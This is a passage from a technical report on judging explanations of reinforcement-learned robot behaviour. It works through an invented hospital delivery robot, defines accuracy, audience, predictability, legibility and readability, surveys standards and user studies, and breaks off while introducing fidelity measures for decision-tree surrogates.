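# Judging Explanations of Learned Robot Behaviour by Accuracy, Audience, Predictability, Legibility and Readability

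## Learned robot policies, their explanations and the five criteria

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. A robot can learn this way to drive through a crowd without anyone specifying how. The resulting rule for behaviour may work very well, but its makers cannot read it.

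Explainable reinforcement learning tries to make such behaviour understandable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers from the field. The explanations in these papers include trees, heat maps, video clips and sentences. Producing an explanation and evaluating it are separate tasks. An explanation may describe the robot inaccurately, be unsuited to its audience, or be too long for anyone to finish. Even an accurate, suitable and short explanation may leave people unable to predict what the robot will do. Five criteria help to distinguish these failures: explanation accuracy, audience, predictability, legibility and readability. Their meanings depend on what a learned policy is and what people can offer as an explanation of one.

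### How a robot learns a policy

In an invented example, a robot carries medicines through a hospital. An ordinary route planner picks its path from the pharmacy to one of two wards, whose doors stand side by side at the end of a long corridor. The learned part of the robot controls only the pace. At every time step, it chooses whether to continue, slow or stop.

The robot's state is the information it acts on, here a list of eight numbers: the robot's speed, the distance to the nearest person, that person's walking speed and heading, the free width of the corridor, the distance to the ward door, the destination, and the battery charge. The robot receives a reward after each action, on a scale that the designers chose. The reward is −1 for each step on the way and 20 for the step that completes a delivery. Passing within half a metre of a person subtracts a further 30. The policy is the learned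 rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

Training aims at the return, which is the total reward over a run, and later rewards usually count for less. In the standard formulation, which Towers (2025) sets out in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks each reward according to how many steps away it lies:

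return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

The action value, or Q-value, is the return to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy π from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … | state *s*, action *a* ]

An optimal policy takes, in every state, the action whose Q-value is highest.

Suppose that γ is 0.9, the robot is three steps from the ward door, and a nurse walks out of a side room just ahead. If the robot slows, it delivers on the fourth step at no risk to her, and the Q-value is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 20 = 11.87. If it stops, it delivers on the fifth step, and the Q-value is 9.68. If it continues, it delivers on the third step, which would be worth 14.3 without the one-in-five chance of passing too close to her on the second step. That risk lowers the Q-value by 0.2 × 0.9 × 30 = 5.4, to 8.9. The robot therefore slows, because slowing has the highest Q-value.

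A person can do this on paper with three actions and one corridor, but the number of states makes it difficult for larger problems. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier survey with the same main title as Saulières's, explains that large or continuous state spaces make it impossible to store the policy or its Q-values exactly, so most methods approximate them with a neural network. Dividing each of the delivery robot's eight readings into 20 levels would already give 25.6 billion states. A small network with two hidden layers of 64 units covers all of them with 4,931 adjustable numbers. No single number represents a rule such as "give way to nurses", and most of the numbers affect most decisions, so reading them all would not tell an engineer why the robot slowed.

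### What people offer as explanations

Researchers have not agreed on how to classify explanations of learned behaviour, as Saulières points out before proposing his own scheme. The different kinds of explanation are easier to tell apart than the schemes for classifying them.

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the policy and that people read in its place. Bastani and colleagues' VIPER algorithm, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), produces a decision tree as the surrogate. The trained network labels states with the actions it would take, and ordinary supervised learning fits a tree to the labels. In *XAI-N*, Roth, Liang and Manocha (2021) extracted a tree from the policy of a robot that navigates among moving obstacles, then edited the tree to reduce faults such as oscillating and getting stuck, without retraining. The edited tree drives the robot,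 so it is no longer quite a surrogate.

Other researchers train a policy that people can read from the start. *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (2020) describes a robotics method in which the action depends on how closely the present state resembles each of a set of prototypical states. The algorithm may pick prototypes only from states that the agent met while learning, which makes training harder but ensures that every prototype is a real situation that a person can inspect. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) write in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that such a model is itself the explanation. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* reserves "interpretability" for this built-in property and "explainability" for what people do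 to a model afterwards. Saulières calls both explanations, and an evaluator can ask the same questions about both.

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most influence a decision. Saulières gives the example of Greydanus and colleagues, who studied agents that play Atari video games. They disturbed small regions of the screen and highlighted those where the disturbance changed the agent's output most. The delivery robot's input is numbers instead of a picture, so its version of a saliency map would be a list of feature scores, perhaps 0.6 for the distance to the nurse, 0.3 for her heading and almost nothing for the battery. Two common tools for computing such scores, LIME and SHAP, come from work on classifiers, which make a single decision rather than a series of them. They may therefore be less suited to explaining a robot's policy. Towers cites a 2019 finding by Agogino and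 colleagues that explanation methods from supervised learning gave "simple insights" into reinforcement learning agents but did not readily give good intuitive explanations.

Reward decomposition takes the Q-value apart into the things the designers rewarded. Juozapaitis and colleagues, whom Saulières cites for the idea, used the parts to work out which goal an agent was pursuing. For the invented robot and the nurse, the parts are these:

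| Action | Delivery | Time on the way | Risk of a close pass | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 16.2 | −1.9 | −5.4 | 8.9 |
| Slow | 14.6 | −2.7 | 0 | 11.9 |
| Stop | 13.1 | −3.4 | 0 | 9.7 |

The bare Q-values show that slowing is best. The fourth column shows that this is because of the risk of a close pass, without which continuing would score over two points higher. Towers splits the same quantity up by time step, giving the reward the agent expects at each of the next several steps. For slowing, these are three small losses and then a gain of 14.6.

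A counterfactual names a change in the situation, ideally the smallest one, that would have changed the action. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a missed train, which you would have caught if you had reached the platform 15 minutes earlier. In the hospital corridor, the robot continues rather than slows when the chance of a close pass is below 9 per cent. "If the nurse had been standing still, the robot would have kept going" is therefore true only if a motionless nurse would bring the chance below that figure. A counterfactual doesn't describe how the robot reached its decision, which Phillips and colleagues count as an advantage for a company with intellectual property to protect. Saulières notes that reinforcement learning has rather few counterfactual methods.

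People can also learn about a robot by watching it, and a behaviour summary saves them from watching everything. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an agent's history of interaction with its environment, extracted moments that help explain its behaviour, and presented them as short video clips. A summary for the delivery robot might contain six clips from a month of driving, and what viewers learn from it would depend on which six were chosen.

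Text is a format more than a method, because a sentence can express almost any of the contents above. Korpan, Epstein and colleagues (2017), in *Why*, built a robot navigator that explains its decisions in natural language to a person travelling with it. The robot reasons with commonsense rules and a learned model of the space, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so its explanations can follow its reasoning fairly directly. A neural-network policy has no such reasoning to put into words. Towers had a large language model turn an agent's expected future rewards into sentences for people without technical training. This adds a second source of error, because the sentences may misreport correct numbers.

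Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as slowing for a particular nurse, while a global explanation describes the policy as a whole. Feature scores and counterfactuals are usually local, and surrogates and behaviour summaries are usually global, but an explanation's form does not determine its scope. Following a single state down a decision tree to its leaf, for example, gives a local explanation from a global one. Video can also explain a single decision, as when Towers showed viewers clips of similar past decisions to explain a present one. Saulières adds an intermediate level, the explanation of a particular sequence of actions, which is probably what an investigator wants after a collision. Scope affects how far an evaluator can generalise a good result, because a set of feature scores may be accurate for one moment in one corridor and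 nowhere else.

### Where the criteria come from

The five criteria appear together in *Explainable and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Roth, Manocha, Sriram and Tabassi, 2024), a book that sorts explanation methods into 42 categories and subcategories and classifies them by twelve attributes. Some attributes describe the type of method: whether it works on any model or only on one type, whether the model explains itself or needs an explanation afterwards, and the method's scope, its format and when it produces the explanation. The others are knowledge limits, explanation accuracy, audience, predictability, legibility, readability and reactivity. Knowing how a method works is enough to classify its explanations as global, but someone has to measure the explanations to claim that they are accurate or readable.

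Two of the book's four authors, Sriram and Tabassi, worked at NIST, and two of the twelve attributes have the same names as principles in the NIST report. Phillips and colleagues set out four principles there:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
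- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

A system satisfies the first principle by giving any reason, even one that is wrong or that no one can follow. The second and third principles concern the quality of the explanation, and Phillips and colleagues keep them separate because an explanation can be intelligible but untrue. The two are also in tension, which matters when an evaluator has to choose between explanations. The fourth principle concerns when a machine should act at all, and none of the five criteria corresponds to it.

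Phillips and colleagues also distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgement was right. Suppose a steel trolley in the invented hospital throws off the robot's distance sensor, so that the robot measures the nearest person at six metres when she is one metre away, and brushes past her. The log reads, "Continued because the nearest person was measured at six metres." That explanation is accurate, even though the decision was bad. On another day the robot is right to stop for a nurse, and its screen reads "Stopped for person ahead", but the policy was responding to a narrow gap beside a parked bed, so the explanation is false. The false explanation is the more dangerous one to believe, because it leads staff to expect the robot to stop for people where there is no bed.

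NIST's "meaningful" principle combines what the five criteria separate into audience and readability. Phillips and colleagues note that developers and end users want different things from an explanation, and that what a person finds meaningful changes with experience. Evaluators therefore have to specify the audience before they can score how understandable an explanation is.

### Readable, legible and predictable robots

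The NIST principles apply to any AI system, including loan models and vehicles, and none of them concerns how a machine moves. Human-robot interaction researchers do study movement, and they were using the words "readable", "legible" and "predictable" well before explainable reinforcement learning emerged, sometimes with the same meaning.

Takayama, Dooley and Ju (2011), in *Expressing Thought*, called a robot's behaviour readable when people can work out what it is doing and reasonably predict what it will do next. They borrowed techniques from film animation, such as showing forethought by having the robot look over a door handle before reaching for it, and showed animated clips of a robot to 273 people online. They measured readability by whether a viewer's description of the robot's intention contained a suitable verb, such as "open" or "enter" for the door, and by how sure the viewer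 felt. Showing forethought made no significant difference to whether viewers used a suitable verb (p = .37), but it did influence how they perceived the robot. The study treated readability as a property of motion that covers both recognising a goal and foreseeing the next action.

In *Towards Legible Robot Navigation*, Lichtenthäler and Kirsch gave "legibility" almost the same double meaning. They defined predictable behaviour by saying that a robot is legible if a person can infer its next actions, goals and intentions, and if it also does what the person expects. They used all three words to search the literature from 2005 to 2013, which was sensible given how other authors used them. *Goal-Predictability vs. Trajectory-Predictability* likewise treats two kinds of predictability as factors of legibility.

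*Legible Robot Motion Planning* distinguishes predictability from legibility by the direction of the observer's inference. Motion is predictable if it matches the action an observer would expect from knowing the goal, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it from the action. Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* illustrates the difference with handwriting. The scrawl people use in their own notes would frustrate anyone who received a letter written that way. In the article's robot example, a hand reaches for one of several objects. The direct reach is predictable, but for much of the way it does not reveal which object the robot is reaching for.

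Lichtenthäler and Kirsch advise that a robot should drive as straight as possible towards its goal, but Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa had found that a sweeping arm movement conveyed the goal better than a direct one. Lichtenthäler and Kirsch acknowledged the conflict and suggested that an arm moving on its own may differ from a robot whose path a person might cross, but they left the question open. The disagreement is probably partly about what "legibility" means. In one of their own experiments, Lichtenthäler and Kirsch measured it by asking people to name the robot's goal, to rate how well its behaviour matched their expectations, and to say how surprising it was. A straight path scores well on the last two questions because it is ordinary, regardless of how clearly it shows the goal.

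The confusion extends beyond these three words. In *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019) reviewed 32 papers and found titles that used the terms transparency, explainability, expressivity, understandability, predictability and communicability, often defined in much the same way. "Readable" has also gained another meaning since Takayama and colleagues wrote. The mixture-of-experts paper calls its policy "human-readable" because a person can read the policy itself, regardless of how the robot's movements look.

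### Working definitions

The definitions below keep the separation by direction of inference and give "readability" back to the thing people read.

| Criterion | Meaning | What it judges |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation accuracy | How truly an explanation describes what the policy does and why | The explanation, against the policy |
| Audience | The people an explanation is for, described by their role, their knowledge and the decision they must take | The match between explanation and person |
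| Predictability | How well people can foresee what the robot will do | The match between a person's forecasts and the behaviour |
| Legibility | How early and surely an observer can tell the robot's goal from its motion | The behaviour |
| Readability | How easily the intended reader can take in the explanation itself, whether text, tree, program or picture | The explanation, in the hands of its reader |

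Fidelity is narrower than accuracy: it is the measured agreement between an explanation, usually a surrogate, and the policy it describes. A decision tree that correctly predicts the delivery robot's action in 95 of 100 states has a fidelity of 95 per cent on those states, but it may make those predictions by splitting on battery charge where the policy responds to people.

A robot can be predictable without any explanation. A porter who has shared a corridor with the delivery robot for a month may forecast its stops fairly well. An explanation deserves credit only for what it adds to such forecasts, so a test of predictability has to compare people who have the explanation with people who do not. *A Metric for ToM in HRI* cites an argument by Huang and colleagues that even people who understand a robot's goal predict its behaviour poorly unless they also understand the trade-offs it makes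 on the way. A nurse may know that the robot is heading for the left-hand ward but not whether it will slow down for her.

The table includes legibility, which applies to the motion itself and needs no separate explanation, because the motion is often all that a passer-by has to go on. A visitor in the corridor has no screen to consult and doesn't know what a surrogate is. If the robot slows ten metres before the two ward doors, it may be giving way to her or preparing to turn in, and she has to decide from its movement alone which door to keep clear of. The robot's reward includes nothing for making that decision easier.

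## Deciding who the explanation is for and what they must do with it

An evaluator begins by writing down who will use the explanation, what question they have, what decision depends on the answer, how long they have to decide, and what happens if they come away believing something false. The evaluator should do this before seeing any test results, because afterwards it is easy to find an audience that the explanation happens to suit.

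### An audience specification for the delivery robot

Explanations of the invented hospital robot have at least four audiences. An engineer maintains its policy. A ward operator, usually a nurse, monitors it on a screen and can pause it. A passer-by shares the corridor with it. An investigator arrives after an accident, such as the one in which a steel trolley disrupted the distance sensor and the robot brushed past a woman.

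| Audience | Question | Decision | Time | Cost of a wrong belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, who knows reinforcement learning | When does the policy fail to slow for people, and why? | Release the policy, retrain it or change the reward | Days | A fault reaches every robot that runs the policy |
| Ward operator, who knows the ward but not the software | Will it stop for the patient ahead? | Leave it running or pause it | Ten seconds | An injured patient, or late medicines |
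| Passer-by, who knows nothing about the robot | Which door is it heading for? | Where to walk | Two seconds | A collision or a blocked doorway |
| Accident investigator, who knows engineering but not this policy | Why did it continue at that moment? | Which cause to report and what repair to demand | Weeks | The real cause remains and someone else gets hurt |

Each column determines part of the later tests. The audience column determines whom to recruit, because testing the operator's screen on the engineer's colleagues would reveal little about nurses. The question column determines which kind of accuracy matters. The engineer asks about many situations, so a surrogate may be enough, but the evaluator has to measure how well it agrees with the policy, above all in states where people are close to the robot. The investigator asks about one moment, so a surrogate that matches the policy in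 95 of 100 states is no use to her if the accident happened in one of the other five.

The test task is the decision each audience has to make. Operators watch the robot approach a patient and predict whether it will continue, slow or stop, some with the explanation and some without. Passers-by have no explanation to read, so their test measures how early they can name the right door from the robot's motion. The time column sets the time limit, so a decision tree that a nurse can follow correctly in a minute fails if she has ten seconds.

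The cost column determines how to count mistakes. Suppose nurses forecast correctly in 80 of 100 trials with a sentence on the screen and in 80 of 100 with a list of feature scores. With the sentence, 5 of the 20 mistakes are forecasts that the robot would stop when it continued, compared with 15 of 20 with the feature scores. Such mistakes can injure a patient, and they are three times as common with the feature scores. An evaluator who had not filled in the cost column beforehand might well report a tie.

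### Audiences in standards, research and law

Published lists of audiences are a useful check on whether a specification has left someone out. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* lists five groups that IEEE 7001-2021, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, is meant to benefit: users, the people who certify a system, accident investigators, expert advisers in legal or administrative proceedings, and the broader public.

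The standard has a separate transparency scale for each group. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, in which every scale runs from 0 to 5. For a robot's users, level 1 is a manual and level 2 is an interactive simulation. Level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 is one that answers "what would you do if …?". For investigators, level 2 is a log of sensor inputs, commands and movements. Level 3 adds the robot's high-level decisions, level 4 adds the reasons for them, and level 5 adds tools for visualising the log.

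The draft defines transparency as a transfer of honest information about causes, in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. This definition includes much of what this report means by explanation accuracy, audience and readability. The draft's levels are cruder than its definition, because an assessor checks only whether the required feature is present. A robot can reach level 3 for users by having a "why" button, even if no nurse has ever found it helpful.

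Winfield and colleagues work through the example of a fictional hospital cleaning robot. Its makers decide that investigators need level 3, so the log will contain decisions but not reasons. Their reasons are that the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. The delivery robot also has few behaviours, but it learned its policy, and an investigator who read "continued" in its log would not know why it did. It therefore needs level 4. But for a neural-network policy, a logged reason is itself an explanation produced by some method, and the investigator has to know how accurate that method is.

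The five groups do not include engineers. Winfield and colleagues count designers, manufacturers and maintainers among the people who apply the standard, rather than those it is meant to benefit. Research on explainable reinforcement learning has had nearly the opposite bias. In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) review earlier work, distinguish practitioners from non-expert end users, and find that most explanations are technical. An accident investigator, who may be an expert in robots but know nothing about Q-values, does not obviously fit either group.

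The EU AI Act divides legal responsibilities between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it, which here would be the hospital. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply "concise, complete, correct and clear" instructions covering the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could make it dangerous, and how to interpret its logs. Where applicable, they must also describe what the system can do to help explain its output.

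Article 14 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, resist relying on it too much, and override or stop it. For the ward operator, this list can be used almost unchanged as the set of decisions to test.

| Person | IEEE 7001-2021 | Reinforcement learning research | EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 |
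|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Applies the standard | Practitioner | Works for the provider, who supplies the information |
| Ward operator | User | Non-expert end user | Overseer, on the deployer's behalf |
| Passer-by | Broader public | No separate group | Not an addressee |
| Accident investigator | Investigator | No separate group | Not an addressee |

Neither article applies yet. After this summer's amendments, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the standalone systems in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in the products that Annex I covers, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

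Even then, the articles may not apply directly to the delivery robot. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the amendments take products under the EU's Machinery Regulation out of the Act's direct application, and let the Commission add requirements for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation instead. A hospital robot probably counts as machinery. Its maker would also have to decide whether the learned policy has a safety function. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, ties that term to what the provider intends, and excludes AI that serves only purposes such as convenience or efficiency. The policy presumably has a safety function if it slows the robot to protect people, but not if a separate emergency brake protects them and the policy only saves time. In either case, an evaluator can use the two articles as a checklist, but has to add the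 passer-by and the investigator.

### How much the audience changes the result

It might seem that a good explanation is good for everyone, and that the specification is mostly paperwork. Two experiments suggest otherwise.

Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, compared explanations based on Q-values with those based on probability of success. They recruited 228 people online and analysed the answers of 183, excluding those who finished the 12-minute survey in under five minutes. Participants saw eight robot actions, each with one explanation of a randomly chosen type. The actions took place in four settings, including a grid-shaped island, an arm sorting coloured objects and a real Nao humanoid walking towards a table. In a simulated navigation task, for example, participants read that the robot had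 moved right either because the action had a Q-value of 0.621 or because it had an 89.7 per cent probability of reaching the table. They rated each explanation's usefulness from 0 to 10.

| Self-rated expertise in machine learning | Explanation by Q-value | Explanation by probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Low, 0–2 (84 people) | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| High, 8–10 (22 people) | 7.33 | 8.36 |

Scores for the two types of explanation differed by 5.6 points among non-experts and by one point among experts. The significance tests compare scores with the midpoint of the scale rather than with each other, so they do not establish which type the experts preferred. The gap among non-experts is too wide for this to matter much. Non-experts also gave somewhat higher ratings to answers that compared the chosen action with an alternative (7.88 against 7.25, for explanations by probability), while experts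 rated such answers slightly lower.

The two types of explanation can even contain the same information. One of the methods that Cruz and colleagues used estimates the probability of success directly from the Q-value:

probability of success ≈ ½ log₁₀(Q / R) + 1, kept between 0 and 1

Here R is the total reward for finishing the task. With R = 1, a Q-value of 0.621 gives 0.897, which participants saw as 89.7 per cent. Changing the scale alone apparently made the number useful to people who had never heard of a Q-value. The new number is no more accurate than the old one, but a nurse who reads "89.7 per cent" will probably take it for a measured success rate.

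Probability of success would be a poor way to explain the delivery robot's action, however well people rate it. The robot delivers the medicines whether it continues, slows or stops for the nurse in the corridor, so the probability would be about the same for all three. The actions differ because continuing carries a one-in-five chance of a close pass. The explanation "Slowed because continuing carried a 20 per cent risk of passing too close" uses a familiar scale and answers the operator's question.

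Participants in Cruz and colleagues' study only gave ratings and did not have to use the explanations. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022), participants had to work in the video game Minecraft with a software robot that collected materials and made parts. They saw either no explanation, a short status phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood", or a decision tree with the active branch highlighted. The researchers had written the robot's policy by hand as a set of small trees, so the tree on the screen was the policy itself and therefore accurate.

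In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each kind of display and answered questions every two minutes. Both the phrase and the tree helped them understand how the robot made decisions. Only the tree significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next, so on this evidence an evaluator would choose the tree.

In the second experiment, 30 people built a house of 89 objects with the robot, as fast as they could, once with each kind of display. Paleja and colleagues labelled 13 of them novices and 17 experts, based on two clusters in their earlier times for building the house alone. The novices finished faster with the status phrase than with either the tree or no explanation, and the tree gave them no significant benefit. The experts were slower with explanations than without. They also did worse when the display included the robot's guess about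 what they were doing as well as its own policy. Paleja and colleagues suggest that a cooperative robot already behaved much as the experts expected, so reading the explanations took more time than it saved.

These groups are small, and the researchers divided them after seeing the solo times, so the exact pattern may not hold up. The policy was also far simpler than a neural network. Still, the tree did best when people only had to watch and answer questions, and lost its advantage when they had to build a house. Describing the audience only as "novices" would therefore not have been specific enough, because the tree's value also depended on the task and the time. Participants nonetheless rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations, which is a reason not to use ratings as a substitute for measuring performance.

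The two studies also mean different things by "expert". Cruz and colleagues' experts said they knew machine learning, while Paleja and colleagues' experts were fast at Minecraft. A senior nurse may know well how people move along her corridor but know nothing about learned policies. The audience entry should record both kinds of knowledge, because her knowledge of the corridor affects how much she needs an explanation, and her knowledge of policies affects which words and numbers she can use.

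### What people ask a robot

The questions in the specification should come from the audience where possible. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, collected 1,893 questions from 100 people. Participants watched videos of household robots or read reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out, then wrote down the questions they would want to ask and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that a robot could answer them.

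Most methods for explaining a learned policy answer "why" questions, but these made up only 9.8 per cent of the collection, and their average importance, 3.58, was the second lowest of 12 categories. The most common questions, at 21.4 per cent, were about details of what the robot had done. The most important, averaging 4.01, were about how it would handle difficulties and make sure it acted correctly, for example what would happen if it dropped something. The differences in importance are modest, since every category averaged above 3.5, but they suggest that the "what would you do if …?" function, which the IEEE draft places at level 4, deserves more attention than it gets.

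An earlier study seems to suggest the opposite. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024) showed 186 people 16 videos of robots succeeding, making errors or being unable to do something, and asked whether and how the robot should communicate afterwards. Except when the robot had behaved normally and succeeded, explaining why was always among the two highest-rated responses, ahead of most alternatives such as apologising or asking for help.

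The difference probably comes from what people had just seen. The videos in the 2025 study came from public demonstrations, in which robots mostly do their jobs, such as folding a shirt, so viewers had little reason to ask why. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) supports this reading. In its kitchen-cleaning scenarios, people wanted explanations more when the robot's action surprised them, and they preferred short ones that gave its intention and the relevant circumstances. The ward operator may therefore need two rows in the specification, one for ordinary mornings, when she wants to know what the robot will do if a patient steps out, and one for when it has stopped for no visible reason and she wants to know why.

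The questions people ask also depend on how they learn about the robot's behaviour. Questions about the details of what it had done made up 36 per cent of those prompted by written reports and 16 per cent of those prompted by videos. An investigator who starts from a log will probably need to settle many factual questions before asking why the policy produced that behaviour.

### Whether fixed groups are too coarse

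Role is a rough guide to what someone knows. One nurse may have a degree in computing while another has never used a touchscreen, and both become more familiar with the robot every week. In Paleja and colleagues' study, novices and experts all had the same role, but the same explanations helped some and hindered others. In the 2025 data from Wachowiak and colleagues, importance ratings varied more between people (standard deviation 0.58 points) than between scenarios (0.26 points).

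Questions also varied with experience of robots. The 76 participants with less experience devoted 23.3 per cent of their questions to what the robot had done, compared with 15.7 per cent for the 24 with more. The more experienced group asked more about potential problems and how the robot made decisions. Only four of the 100 had programmed a robot, so this is a comparison among members of the public, and we can infer little about engineers from it. Wachowiak and colleagues also expect questions to change with repeated use, perhaps from what the robot can do to why it has departed from its usual behaviour. They could not test this because each participant saw a given robot do a given task only once.

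One approach is to adapt explanations to the person. Wachowiak and colleagues mention a 2025 system by Gebellí and colleagues in which a large language model builds a profile of each user from past interactions and uses it to tailor the robot's explanations. In principle, such a system could give a full sentence to a new nurse and a single word to a colleague who has worked with the robot for months.

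It is less clear what the profile should contain. Kopecka, Such and Luck point out in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition* that it is hard to tell which characteristics of a user matter most. The 2024 study by Wachowiak and colleagues found no significant correlation between individual factors, such as general attitudes to robots, and the responses people wanted. The 2025 study did find that people with more positive attitudes thought it more important for robots to answer their questions. But attitudes and experience together explained only 14.1 per cent of the variation in importance ratings, and wanting answers does not show that a person needs a particular kind of answer. A record of what the person has already seen the robot do, and which predictions they got wrong, might be a better basis than a personality questionnaire.

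Adaptation also makes accuracy harder to check. An engineer can compare one fixed sentence with the policy before the robot goes into service, but cannot do the same for every new sentence a language model writes for each nurse. Wachowiak and colleagues also warn that such a model may invent answers when it has no access to the robot's logs. A safer design would fix the facts for each decision and let the system vary only how many it shows and how it words them. The robot should also log the version shown on the screen, because an investigator will want to know what the operator was told.

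Some audiences can't have a profile. A visitor who meets the robot for two seconds has no history with it, and everyone in the corridor sees the same motion.

For the ward operator, the test should compare the adapted explanation with the best fixed one for that role, because a fixed sentence might also do better than no explanation. It should still include a group with no explanation, since the experts in Paleja and colleagues' study did best without one. It should also include a simpler kind of adaptation, in which the screen shows a short status and gives the reason only when the nurse asks for it. This lets the nurse decide what she needs and requires no profile of her.

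The role is still the right starting point, because it determines the decision and the consequences of an error, and a nurse's degree in computing does not change either. The evaluator should also account for the range of experience within each role by choosing subgroups before the test, recruiting enough people in each, and reporting their results separately. The same nurses should be tested again after some months. If the sentence on the screen helps them in their first week but slows them down by the third month, the hospital needs a way to turn it off.

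## Measuring how closely a simplified model matches the policy

The engineer who maintains the delivery robot wants to know when its policy fails to slow for people. A decision tree could show this for every situation at once, but only if it acts as the neural network would. Fidelity measures show how closely the two match. Different measures can rank the same two trees in opposite orders, so the engineer has to know what each one measures. It also helps to know how the tree was made, because some methods introduce errors that a careless test will miss.

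### How VIPER builds a decision tree

The obvious way to make a surrogate is to record each state the policy reaches and the action it takes there, then fit a tree to those records. The tree therefore learns only from situations that the policy gets into. Suppose the tree slows the robot one step later than the policy would. The robot is now closer to the nurse, and moving faster, than it ever is under the policy. No recorded state resembles this one, so the tree's next action is little better than a guess, and a bad guess takes the robot even further from the recorded states.

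*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on the number of errors a surrogate makes when it controls the run itself. If the surrogate errs with probability ε on the states that the policy visits, it can make up to T²ε errors, on average, in a run of T steps. With an error rate of 1 per cent and runs of 100 steps, we would expect one error per run if errors did not lead to further errors. The bound is 100, or one error at every step. Most tasks produce fewer errors than that, but in some the number does grow with the square of the run's length.

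Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It lets the surrogate drive during training and has the original policy supply the action it would have taken. VIPER, the algorithm from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adds a weight for each state:

1. Run the current tree in the simulator and record the states it visits. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the original policy drives.
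2. Have the original policy label each recorded state with its own action.
3. Add these labelled states to the ones from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from the whole collection, choosing states in proportion to how much the worst action would cost there.
5. Fit a new tree to that training set.
6. Repeat from step 1 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep whichever tree did best in validation.

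The weight in step 4 is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return to expect from following the original policy from state *s*, and the minimum is the Q-value of the worst available action.

When the invented robot is three steps from the ward door in an empty corridor, continuing is worth 14.3 and stopping, the worst action, is worth 9.7, so the weight is the difference, 4.6. If a nurse steps out so close that continuing is certain to bring the robot within half a metre of her on the second step, continuing is worth −12.7 and slowing is worth 11.9. The weight is then 24.6, so VIPER draws this state about five times as often as the empty corridor.

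The result is less reassuring for the nurse in the original example. Continuing there carried a one-in-five chance of a close pass, yet the state has a weight of only 3.0, less than the empty corridor's. The weights follow the reward the designers chose, which penalizes a pointless stop near the door more than a modest risk to a nurse. An engineer who cares mainly about people should check a few weights by hand before relying on them.

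VIPER also treats all wrong actions in a state alike. When the nurse is very close, stopping is worse than slowing by 2.2 and continuing is worse by 24.6, but the tree-fitting step gives both errors the same weight, 24.6. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) describes a successor that evaluates every action in order to select the best one.

Other successors changed where the training states come from. *MSVIPER* (Roth, Liang and colleagues, 2022) trained trees for robots that navigate indoors and over rough ground, using runs sampled from several scenarios of varying difficulty. The original policy drives every run, so the variety comes from the scenarios and not from the tree's own mistakes. On a simulated obstacle-avoidance task, the tree earned an average reward of 0.30 per step, against 0.29 for the neural network and 0.23 for a tree trained in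 a single scenario. On a harder task, finding a person in a warehouse and following them, it earned 0.19, twice the single-scenario tree's reward but only 41 per cent of the network's 0.464. The tree must therefore have been behaving rather differently from the network.

For teams of agents, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, grew one tree per agent and used the unfinished trees to predict what teammates would do. They evaluated the trees by performance because the trees were meant to replace the neural networks. Much of the VIPER literature has the same aim, which is why it so often reports return. An engineer who keeps running the network and uses the tree only to understand it needs to know how closely the two match.

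### Counting matching actions

These are the main measures she can choose from:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Action agreement | Share of the policy's own states in which policy and surrogate give the same action |
| Balanced agreement | Agreement for each of the policy's actions separately, then the average of those figures |
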